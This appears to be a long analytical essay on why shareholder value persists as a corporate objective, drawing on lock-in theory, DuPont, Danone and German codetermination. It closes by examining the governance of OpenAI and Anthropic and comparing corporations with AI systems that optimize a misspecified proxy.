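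Larger fines might have made companies hide even more information, so Shapira and Zingales put more weight on getting it out sooner, for example by rewarding whistleblowers. They calculate that if DuPont had paid the same penalties ten years earlier, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been worth buying if the chance of having to pay them was above 7.4%.

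### Would another objective have stopped it?

If the executives had known how much harm they were doing, a small change in the company's objective would have been enough to make them buy the incinerator. It cost only about 5% as much as the harm it would have prevented, so a company that cared about its neighbours one tenth as much as about its shareholders would have bought it even with no chance of a penalty.

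But shareholder value cannot fully explain DuPont's conduct. The company began releasing C8 in 1951, when managers described their job as balancing the interests of many groups, and it knew by the early 1960s that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. It also had a reputation for treating its stakeholders unusually well. A manager who cared mainly about the company's survival or jobs at the plant would also have had reasons to protect Teflon. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales point out that the memo left out key facts, so some of those present may not have understood what they were choosing.

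Zingales and Hart had earlier proposed that shareholders vote on such decisions. Zingales and Shapira doubt that a vote would have helped at DuPont. One large shareholder stood to lose so much money from curbing the pollution that concern for the neighbours would probably not have changed his vote. The others could have objected only if they had known about the danger, and the company was unlikely to tell them.

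## Why the objective has been hard to replace

Shareholder value has had prominent critics since the 1980s, and in 2019 even the Business Roundtable, which had endorsed it in 1997, announced a commitment to all stakeholders. Yet large American companies still pay their top executives mainly for financial results. One possible reason is lock-in, meaning that companies keep the objective because switching has become difficult, even if a better one exists. Another is that it works better than the alternatives. Either would explain why the objective has lasted, so its age is not evidence for one over the other.

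### Keyboards and corporations

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the standard example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Around 1870 Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Later machines avoided jams in other ways, and some had a more sensible layout, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But typists had begun to learn touch typing on QWERTY. Employers therefore bought QWERTY machines, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout, and by about 1905 the main makers of rival machines offered it too.

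David identified three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of the system have to match, as a typist's training must match the keyboard. The system has to become cheaper to use as more people adopt it, and people must have made investments they cannot easily reverse. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

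*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the idea mathematically. People choose between two technologies, one person at a time, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The table shows one of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*.

| People who have already adopted it | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
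|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, which yields 10, over B, which yields 4. A is then slightly better for the next person, while B still yields 4, so they choose A too. After 90 people have chosen A, it yields 19. B would have yielded 31 if they had all chosen it, but nobody had a reason to choose it first.

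In another version, half the people prefer A by 2 points, half prefer B by 2 points, and each option gains 1 point for every ten people who adopt it. Chance decides who arrives early. Once A is ahead by more than 20 people, even those who prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, Arthur called an outcome flexible if an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs could still alter what some later people choose. A locked-in outcome is not flexible, so a small tax or subsidy will not shift it.

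The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that such mistakes last. As Puffert explains, they argued that if people can see that B is better, B's owner can sell it below cost to the first users and make the money back later. If that would cost more than it gained, they argued, keeping A is efficient. They also challenged David's example, citing studies in which the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most 2–6% more efficient than QWERTY.

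An investor can buy a company, change its objective and keep any extra profit. It is therefore hard to believe that most companies could earn much more by abandoning shareholder value without anyone having noticed. This argument is weaker if the gains from a different objective would go to workers or neighbours, because the investor could not collect them.

In *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance*, Bebchuk and Roe (1999) applied these ideas to companies. They asked why most large American companies had scattered shareholders while 85% of a sample of large German ones had a shareholder with at least a quarter of the votes, even though the two economies had become similar. Part of their answer is that the best structure for a company depends on what already surrounds it. They stress that a structure can therefore depend on history and still be efficient.

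Suppose a company would be worth $100 million to everyone it affects under its present objective and $110 million under a new one. If switching costs $15 million, the company is locked in, but it is right not to switch. If switching costs $3 million and the company still does not switch, it is locked in for a worse reason, probably because the people who decide would lose by it. If the company would be worth only $90 million under the new objective, the old one persists because it works better, and the cost of switching is irrelevant.

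### What happened at Danone

Managers who pursue a broader objective can lose their jobs, because shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss them. In June 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone voted by more than 99% to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a legal form in which a company writes social and environmental aims into its articles. Its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told the shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. The board dismissed him in March 2021, after the investment firms Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners campaigned for a change of leadership.

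The Danone case is ambiguous. The company kept its new legal form and stated aims after Faber left, and the investors had complained mainly that its shares had done worse than those of competitors such as Nestlé. A defender of shareholder value could say that they removed Faber because he managed poorly, not because of his broad mission. Faber had also announced up to 2,000 job cuts in November 2020, so the mission had not freed him from pressure to cut costs. Shareholders seem to have accepted a broader objective as long as it did not come with poor returns.

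A study of 2011–2019 by Zaccone, Shin and Ryan, cited in *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?* (Rajan, Ramella and Zingales, 2023), provides some evidence from a larger group of companies. Activist investors were less likely to target companies whose chief executives used the language of shareholder value in their annual letters, and more likely to target those whose chief executives wrote about value for stakeholders. Companies that write about stakeholders may differ in other ways, but a cautious chief executive could reasonably take this as a warning.

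### Those who decide own shares

Executives also have their own money at stake. By Frydman and Saks's figures, a 2% fall in the share price would have cost a typical top officer of a large company about $456,000 in the early 2000s. An executive might lose that much by adopting a policy that hurt shareholders slightly and helped workers a great deal.

Bebchuk and Roe show how a controlling stake can block a change that would raise a company's total value. Suppose one shareholder owns half of a company worth $100 million, and the benefits of control raise this shareholder's part to $60 million, leaving $40 million for the others. Without a controlling shareholder, the company would be worth $110 million, and each half would be worth $55 million. The controller would refuse the change because it would lose $5 million, even though the other shareholders would gain $15 million. It would agree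 only if the change made the company worth more than $120 million.

The other shareholders could in principle pay the controller to agree, but each would leave it to the rest to contribute. Workers and neighbours who wanted a company to change its objective would face the same difficulty. There are usually more of them, and they are less organized.

Many people who have never run a company now have an interest in high share prices. Institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds held less than 40% of the shares of the largest American companies in 1980 and around 75% in 2020. A worker whose retirement savings are in such a fund may gain when another company freezes wages. Most workers would probably lose more from slower wage growth than they gained on their savings, but fund managers are responsible only for the savings.

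Bebchuk and Roe add that people who do well under an existing arrangement have more money and influence to protect it in law. American managers used their influence in the 1980s to obtain laws against takeovers, so lobbying by powerful insiders does not always favour shareholders. Legal rules also affect how easily anyone can propose a different objective. Investors have often pressed for social and environmental aims through proposals that shareholders vote on at annual meetings. Rajan and colleagues found more such proposals at companies where signatories of the United Nations' principles for responsible investment held more of the shares. In September 2026, the SEC moved to abolish its rules on shareholder proposals (Beyoud 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). If it goes ahead, investors will lose one of their main ways to press for social and environmental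 aims.

### Parts that fit together

Suppose a board decides to count each job it preserves as worth $40,000 a year on top of profit. Its executives still hold options that lose value if the share price falls. Analysts still forecast its earnings per share and report that it has missed their forecasts. Proxy advisers, the firms that tell funds how to vote, have long compared chief executives' pay with total shareholder return, and SEC rules require the company to publish the two side by side. If the board changes its pay plan to reward preserving jobs, outsiders will think it is rewarding executives for failure.

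This resembles David's first condition, that the parts of a system have to match. Bebchuk and Roe call such parts complementary. For example, scattered ownership works better where companies publish clear accounts and can be taken over, but accountants and bankers learn the necessary skills only where many companies have scattered owners. Similarly, analysts have little reason to learn to value a company's treatment of its workers while investors pay them to predict earnings.

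Most of these parts are not very hard to change one at a time. A stock option usually expires after ten years, and the SEC can rewrite a disclosure rule in about two. The lasting obstacle to changing the keyboard was typists' existing training, and managers' training may be the corporate equivalent. Someone who gets a business degree at 28 may still be running companies at 65. Wages grew more slowly under business graduates at Danish firms, most of them unlisted, which suggests that managers' ideas can matter even without analysts or proxy advisers.

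David later suggested that economists themselves were locked in, because they had put so much effort into learning one way of thinking that they resisted another. Managers who have spent their careers reading financial reports may find it similarly hard to learn to run a company by some other measure.

### Theories that help to make themselves true

A theory of how people behave can also change how they behave. In *How and why theories matter*, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009) defend their 2005 argument that the assumptions of economics can create the self-interested behaviour they predict. They argue this happens through the way companies organize work, ideas of what is normal, and the words people use.

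For example, a company that believes managers work only for money may offer them large bonuses and supervise them closely. The job then attracts people who care a lot about bonuses, and managers who would have worked hard anyway begin to expect pay for extra effort. After a few years the company finds its managers do little without a bonus, and concludes that its original belief was correct.

Felin and Foss replied that only true theories have a lasting effect, since the facts eventually contradict false ones. Ferraro and colleagues answered that some theories can confirm themselves, though not all. This distinction applies to the claims behind shareholder value. Companies can make it true that managers care about the share price by paying them in shares, but whether a higher share price benefits society depends on facts that managers' beliefs don't change. DuPont's C8, for example, was toxic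 regardless of what its executives thought they owed the town.

Jung and Dobbin (2016) argue in *Agency Theory as Prophecy* that Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper presented a utopia as a description of how the modern company serves its scattered shareholders, and that readers then used it as a blueprint. Boards, analysts and fund managers began to perform the roles described in agency theory.

This probably explains why shareholder value persisted better than it explains how it began, because the phrase was already spreading before economists cited the paper much. Dobbin and Jung had also found earlier that companies mostly took only the parts of the blueprint that encouraged risk, so the theory was not fully self-fulfilling.

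### What companies write and what they pay for

If companies had replaced shareholder value, both what they say and how they pay their executives should have changed. Rajan and colleagues checked both, starting with 8,962 annual letters to shareholders from the 150 largest American companies of each year from 1955 to 2020. They classified 4,500 paragraphs by hand, then trained a language model to recognize 13 kinds of goal in the rest, from profit and market share to philanthropy and the environment. About 85% of the goals the model identified were correct, and it found about 81% of the goals that were there.

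Only a third of the letters in 1955 stated any goal, and those that did stated about two. By 2020 every letter stated at least one, and the average was about seven. The number of companies that mentioned profit or some other benefit to shareholders rose steadily from 1955 to 1990, with no jump after Friedman's essay. Hardly any company used the phrase "shareholder value" as a goal before 1980, but 59% of those that stated goals did so in 1997. In the 2010s companies began to drop the phrase.

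In the 1980s and 1990s, companies adopted shareholder value while increasingly promising something to customers and employees in their letters, so the period does not seem to have been one of devotion to a single aim. Companies seem to have had mixed reasons for adding goals. Those that had paid environmental penalties were more likely to announce environmental goals the next year. After the opioid epidemic became a national scandal around 2015, seven large companies that distributed opioids became more likely to mention 8 of the 13 goals, including ethics. This fits Jensen's suspicion that a manager with many objectives can use them to avoid blame.

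Pay changed far less. Rajan and colleagues, whose detailed figures start in 2008, found that the share of companies using any non-financial measure to set top executives' pay rose from 33% in 2008 to 45% in 2020. But even at those companies, such measures determined only 3% of pay in 2008 and 4% in 2020. They report that about 96% of pay is linked to the share price and other financial measures, but this figure appears to cover everything else, including fixed salaries, which made up 10–12% of pay. The part that varies with financial results is therefore probably about 85%.

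An executive paid $10 million at one of those companies would have had about $400,000 of it tied to all non-financial goals, including safety, diversity and emissions. Still, companies that stated an environmental goal were more likely to have programmes to match. Of 37 ratings of such programmes, 12 were better at these companies and 2 were worse. Actual results were less encouraging, with 3 of 14 ratings better and 2 worse. At companies that stated a social goal, none of the 13 ratings of results was better.

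Rajan and colleagues think that most companies treat customers and employees as a means to long-run value for shareholders, so they do not conclude from this that companies are trapped. Such companies have no need to pay managers separately for serving customers and employees. It may also be wise not to pay for goals that are hard to measure, since a large bonus for a poor measure of safety could distort managers' decisions as badly as a bonus for quarterly profit. The study is therefore good evidence that the objective has survived a great change in what companies say, but it does not show why.

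### The Business Roundtable's changes of mind

The Business Roundtable has revised its account of corporate purpose several times. The table compares its statements with the letters that large companies wrote at about the same time.

| Year | The Roundtable's position | What companies' letters said |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Companies should weigh the effects of their decisions on all their constituents | About 6% had "shareholder value" as a goal in 1980 |
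| 1990 | Companies serve both their shareholders and society as a whole | 89% had some goal of profit or benefit to shareholders |
| 1997 | The main aim is to generate returns for the owners | 59% of those with goals named "shareholder value" |
| 2019 | Companies share a commitment to all their stakeholders | 91% had a social or environmental goal in 2020 |

The 1997 statement said that other groups' interests mattered only as "a derivative of the duty to stockholders." It rejected balancing those interests against stockholders' because a board would have no criterion for settling conflicts. Jensen made the same argument four years later. The 2019 statement was only about 300 words long, and Cheffins points out that it did not specifically mention shareholders until the second-to-last paragraph.

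Rajan and colleagues think that in both 1997 and 2019 the Roundtable was mostly writing down what its members already said, although newspapers treated the 2019 statement as a major change. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita checked whether the companies that signed in 2019 then did anything differently. They also asked who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said the chief executive had approved it without a board vote. A board would normally expect to vote on a real change in the company's purpose.

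Bebchuk and Tallarita then read the documents of more than a hundred of these companies. Most kept a commitment to shareholder primacy in their governance guidelines, including many that had updated the guidelines since the statement. When shareholders proposed that companies put the statement into effect, most of the companies replied that signing it did not require them to change how they treated stakeholders. Directors' pay still depended heavily on the share price. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was "mostly for show".

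The chief executives may also have changed nothing because they believed they were already treating their stakeholders well, as Bebchuk and Tallarita acknowledge. But a company that was already balancing everyone's interests would not have needed guidelines that put shareholders first.

### The case that it works better

Defenders of shareholder value can explain all this without lock-in. On their view, companies talk about stakeholders because the public likes it, and keep paying managers for financial results because nothing else holds them to account as well. They can add that investors have had forty years to find a better objective and would have profited from doing so. Hansmann and Kraakman claimed in 2001 that shareholder primacy had won the argument, and they based this partly on the poor record of the alternatives.

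New companies provide some evidence that the ordinary corporation has lasted because it works well. Bebchuk and Roe observe that a founder who sells shares for the first time bears the full effect of the chosen structure on the company's value, because buyers will pay less for a bad one. Founders have no old habits to protect, yet most American founders still choose an ordinary corporation. However, American investors, lawyers and analysts are used to ordinary corporations, and founders bear only the effect on the share price, not the effect on workers or neighbours.

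Companies that stated a goal of shareholder value in their shareholder letters did not have higher returns, faster-growing dividends or larger gains in profitability over the next five years than other companies, and their sales and assets grew more slowly. But companies tended to state this goal when they were doing badly, and nearly all companies paid their executives for financial results, whether or not they stated it. The comparison is therefore little evidence about the effects of pursuing shareholder value, because it separates companies only by what they wrote in their letters.

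Germany has a more substantial alternative, a law that gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies and a third at many smaller ones. These boards appoint and oversee the managers. In 1979, Jensen and Meckling asked why a law was necessary if the arrangement was good for both workers and owners. They expected owners to invest less, because workers with power over the company could claim the returns once the owners had paid for the machines.

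Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* using a reform of August 1994. The reform exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees from having to give workers a third of board seats, but older ones still had to. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the reform should otherwise have been similar.

The companies with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker, the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling feared. They also outsourced less of their work. Worker directors had no clear effect on profitability or borrowing costs. But the workers did not receive higher pay relative to similar workers elsewhere, or a larger share of the company's gains. Jäger and colleagues suggest that worker directors may have helped the two sides communicate and bargain over investment.

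These results are evidence against the belief that any departure from shareholder control will ruin a company. They do not show that worker directors change a company's objective, since shareholders still held two thirds of the seats and could outvote them. They also do not cover the largest companies, where workers hold half the seats.

They also suggest an answer to Jensen and Meckling's question. If worker directors make no clear difference to profit, owners have no reason to introduce them and little reason to fight hard to remove them, so each system could survive without being better than the other. Bebchuk and Roe call this a case of multiple optima, in which two arrangements are about equally good and each country keeps the one it has.

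### Telling lock-in from fitness

Some observations would help to separate the two explanations, and others would not.

| Observation | If the objective is locked in | If it works better |
|---|---|---|
| One company changes its objective alone | It struggles | It struggles |
| All the companies in a country change together | They do as well as before, or better | They do worse, and change back when they can |
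| A rule that favours the objective disappears | Companies begin to try other objectives | Little changes |
| A new company starts where investors and managers are used to something else | It follows local practice | It chooses shareholder value anyway |

Danone belongs in the first row, so the case settles little. The German reform comes closest to the second row. It favours lock-in or multiple optima over the view that shareholder control is clearly superior, but only for a modest change at fairly small companies.

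The third explanation has been partly tested. Congress ended the tax advantage for performance pay in 2017, and by 2020 companies had moved only a small share of pay to non-financial goals. This favours the view that companies prefer financial measures, or at least shows that the system did not depend on the tax rule. But three years is a short time, and the analysts, proxy advisers and disclosure rules remained. If lock-in comes from several parts working together, removing one may have no effect.

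Bebchuk and Roe found that countries kept their different ownership structures for decades while their economies grew more alike, which is what one would expect from lock-in. But a company's ownership structure is not the same as its objective, and German companies were paying more attention to shareholders by the late 1990s.

David warned that it is hard to judge how much path dependence matters, because this requires comparing what happened with what might have happened instead, and counting the gains and losses along the way as well as at the end. The comparison also needs a measure of success other than profit or the share price. DuPont's decision to keep releasing C8 would count in favour of shareholder value by either of those measures, because neither includes the harm to its neighbours.

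## AI companies with a different stated objective

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say that they exist to make advanced AI benefit humanity. Unlike Danone, which adopted a broader objective long after it was founded, they started with one. Both need far more money than donors could supply, so they have raised it from investors who want a return. They are testing whether a company can keep a different objective while depending on people whose objective is shareholder value.

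### What a public benefit corporation must do

Both companies are now public benefit corporations under Delaware law. They have shareholders and can make profits, but their charters name a public benefit. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the SEC before selling shares to the public, gives its benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

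The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get. This is like telling the manager in Jensen's factory example to value jobs without stating w. A board that gives the public benefit very little weight can still say it has struck a balance. A court will accept the decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and did not choose something that nobody of sound judgment would approve. Directors of ordinary corporations have similar protection under the business judgment rule.

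Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so Anthropic gave many more of its investors the right to sue when it listed its shares. But few investors will go to court to make their company earn less. Members of the public cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it can choose its own standards and does not need an outside audit.

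The form therefore protects directors who give up profit more than it restrains those who don't. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this protection with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. This probably overstates the duty, since Delaware courts let the boards of Time and Airgas turn down high bids. But those boards could argue that their own plans were worth more to shareholders, whereas the board of a public benefit corporation could refuse a buyer simply because it did not trust the buyer with the product.

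### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, notes that the size of the cap is not transparent.

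In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and free it from the control of its nonprofit parent. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. After strong opposition, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the conversion in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

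The nonprofit kept its control but gave up its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. Suppose the caps had limited investors to $200 billion in total and the company turned out to be worth $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $800 billion, whereas a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. The stake is worth more only if the company is worth less than about $270 billion. Investors also used to gain nothing from profits above the caps, and now they share in them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that the new design gives OpenAI more latitude to pursue profit.

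An agreement with California's attorney general lets the Foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, although the chair of the safety committee does not. The Foundation is supposed to restrain the company, but its own wealth depends on the value of its stake in the company.

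On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who then answered to no shareholders, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The episode shows that directors who don't answer to shareholders can still be overruled by people the company can't do without. It doesn't show investors overruling a safety decision, because an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders, when other groups around the companies may be a bigger threat to their missions.

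### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gave partial control of its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single share, which pays nothing but lets it elect four of the seven directors.

According to Ortutay, the trust nominates the director for the fourth seat but cannot appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust can therefore choose only three directors on its own, which is less than a majority.

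Through a separate company, the seven founders also own a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the special share keeps this percentage however many shares Anthropic issues, and disappears once the separate company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then switch to staggered elections, the defence that Craigslist used against eBay. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

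As a result, according to the filing, outside investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The filing is less clear about the decisions that matter most for safety. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, could find no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The filing also does not commit Anthropic to a particular way of measuring its benefit to humanity.

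Investors bought the shares anyway. On November 18, Anthropic priced them at $83, above the range it had expected, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Trading opened the next day at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price gave no sign that investors expected the public benefit to cost them a great deal. They may have thought that the mission and the profits would rarely conflict.

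### Takeovers, votes and pay

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind also says its mission is to benefit humanity, but its owner, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation whose directors owe their duty to its shareholders. When Google, now owned by Alphabet, went public in 2004, its prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding.

| Pressure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
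| Hostile takeover | Blocked, because the Foundation appoints the board | Blocked while enough founders stay, and harder than usual afterwards | Very difficult, because two founders hold about half the votes |
| Investors' votes | Cannot choose directors | Cannot outvote the founders | Can rarely outvote the founders |
| Pay and wealth in shares | Remains for staff | Remains for founders and staff, but not trustees | Remains |
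| Need for outside money | Remains | Remains | Weaker, because advertising brings in large profits |

So the ordinary corporation also escapes two of the three pressures that spread shareholder value, but through its founders' votes, as Meta does, rather than a public benefit charter. At Anthropic, too, most of the directors' freedom from these pressures comes from the special shares. The charter mainly changes what the directors may say they are doing with that freedom.

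None of the three structures removes the incentive that comes from owning shares. Anthropic's founders each hold about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A 1% rise in the share price is worth about $200 million to each founder, compared with about $228,000 for a typical top officer of a large company in the early 2000s. It is also far more than the nearly $18 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was paid for 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce the $200 million to $40 million. But someone who plans to give money away can still want the share price to rise so that they can give more.

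Employees have similar reasons to watch the share price. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, when one brokerage had already set a price target of $150. If Anthropic's directors ever tried to stop a profitable product, they would need the support of employees whose savings depended on it, just as OpenAI's directors needed their employees' support in 2023.

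The need for outside money may be the strongest pressure. Unlike large companies in the managerial decades, Anthropic cannot pay for its growth out of retained profits. Mowshowitz estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the $16.8 billion he gives for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was growing by about 45% a quarter, so the commitments are less reckless than that sounds. But they resemble the heavy debts in a leveraged buyout, because a company that must pay for computers whether or not it sells anything has little room to turn revenue away.

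### Whether structure changes conduct

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque, compares the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with what the companies have done. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published it on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The study concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any tension in favour of financial interest.

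Lévesque's argument rests partly on how the companies raise money. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and it still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque doubts that a company under such pressure has the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so would hurt its finances. OpenAI's history fits this argument, because its leaders justified the 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control by saying the company needed investment.

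Three AI companies with different structures all moved toward allowing military use of their AI in 2024. Briefly's *How AI Companies Got Caught Up in US Military Efforts* recounts that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed such use at the start of the year. OpenAI dropped its ban that January. In November Meta opened its models to defence uses, and a few days later Anthropic did the same and announced a partnership with the defence firm Palantir.

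It is hard to say whether this counts as abandoning the mission. Someone could support military work because they believe humanity will be safer if democracies have the best AI, and Dario Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Anthropic has since had a public standoff with the Pentagon, which would be odd if it cared only about revenue, since the Pentagon is a large customer. A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity can justify both the military work and the standoff, which is the difficulty Jensen saw in stakeholder theory.

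Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of structure. They compete for the same customers, staff and chips, so they might behave alike even if structure would matter at a company with less competition. The study makes a good case that structure alone does not guarantee much. The claim that companies always follow their financial interest goes further, and one decision against that interest would refute it.

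Lévesque (2026), who announced the study in *Coming Soon*, expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' missions further but also to give outsiders new ways to hold them to those missions, through shareholder activism and securities law. Activist shareholders at Anthropic can embarrass the founders but not outvote them. Securities law may be more useful, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, including about safety. Roberto Tallarita, whose work with Bebchuk found little substance in the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, warns policymakers in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) that trusting AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

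### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay.

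The cost to Anthropic depends on what the next model would have earned. If it would have raised revenue by 20%, or about $3.4 billion a quarter, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, only about 0.1% of the company's value at the offer price. The loss could be much bigger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause in releases may cost more, since it has no fixed end and keeps finished products off the market, but Anthropic can keep selling its existing models.

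Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up with its announced six-week pause in pretraining. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

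The effect on the pace of AI seems to be small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the later training run can start with better methods. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

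These steps are evidence against the claim that financial interest always wins, but they are also compatible with pursuing shareholder value over the long run. A stolen model or a serious accident could cost Anthropic far more than $1.6 billion, and Alphabet's directors could lawfully order the same delay for that reason. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist whom Ortutay quotes, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. A decision that made Anthropic less valuable even in the long run would be stronger evidence.

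Anthropic's own documents suggest that it will slow down less alone than it would under a rule for the whole industry. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that most measures to slow AI development have to cover the whole industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its AI. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make every leading company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its AI. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is less than a quarter as long.

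## Corporations and AI systems as optimizers of a proxy

OpenAI and Anthropic are companies under pressure to become more valuable, and they build AI systems by training them to score well on a measure. The history of shareholder value is evidence about AI if the same mechanism makes companies and AI systems go wrong, but only a source of metaphors if the two merely look alike. Several mathematical results describe when pursuing a proxy does harm, and one can compare their assumptions with what companies did.

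### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several goods and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. All the goods draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the machine can produce more of one only by producing less of another.

Suppose a video service values its users' watch time, x, and their well-being, y, equally, so its target is x + y. Only watch time is easy to measure, so the service sets its recommendation program to maximize x. Users have limited attention, represented here by the constraint x² + y² ≤ 100, and neither x nor y can be negative.

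| Watch time (x) | Well-being (y) | Target (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the program works as the service hoped. Raising watch time from 2 to 6 lowers well-being by less than 2 points. But the last 0.2 points of watch time lower well-being by 2 points, and the service ends up worse off than when it started, even though watch time is five times as high.

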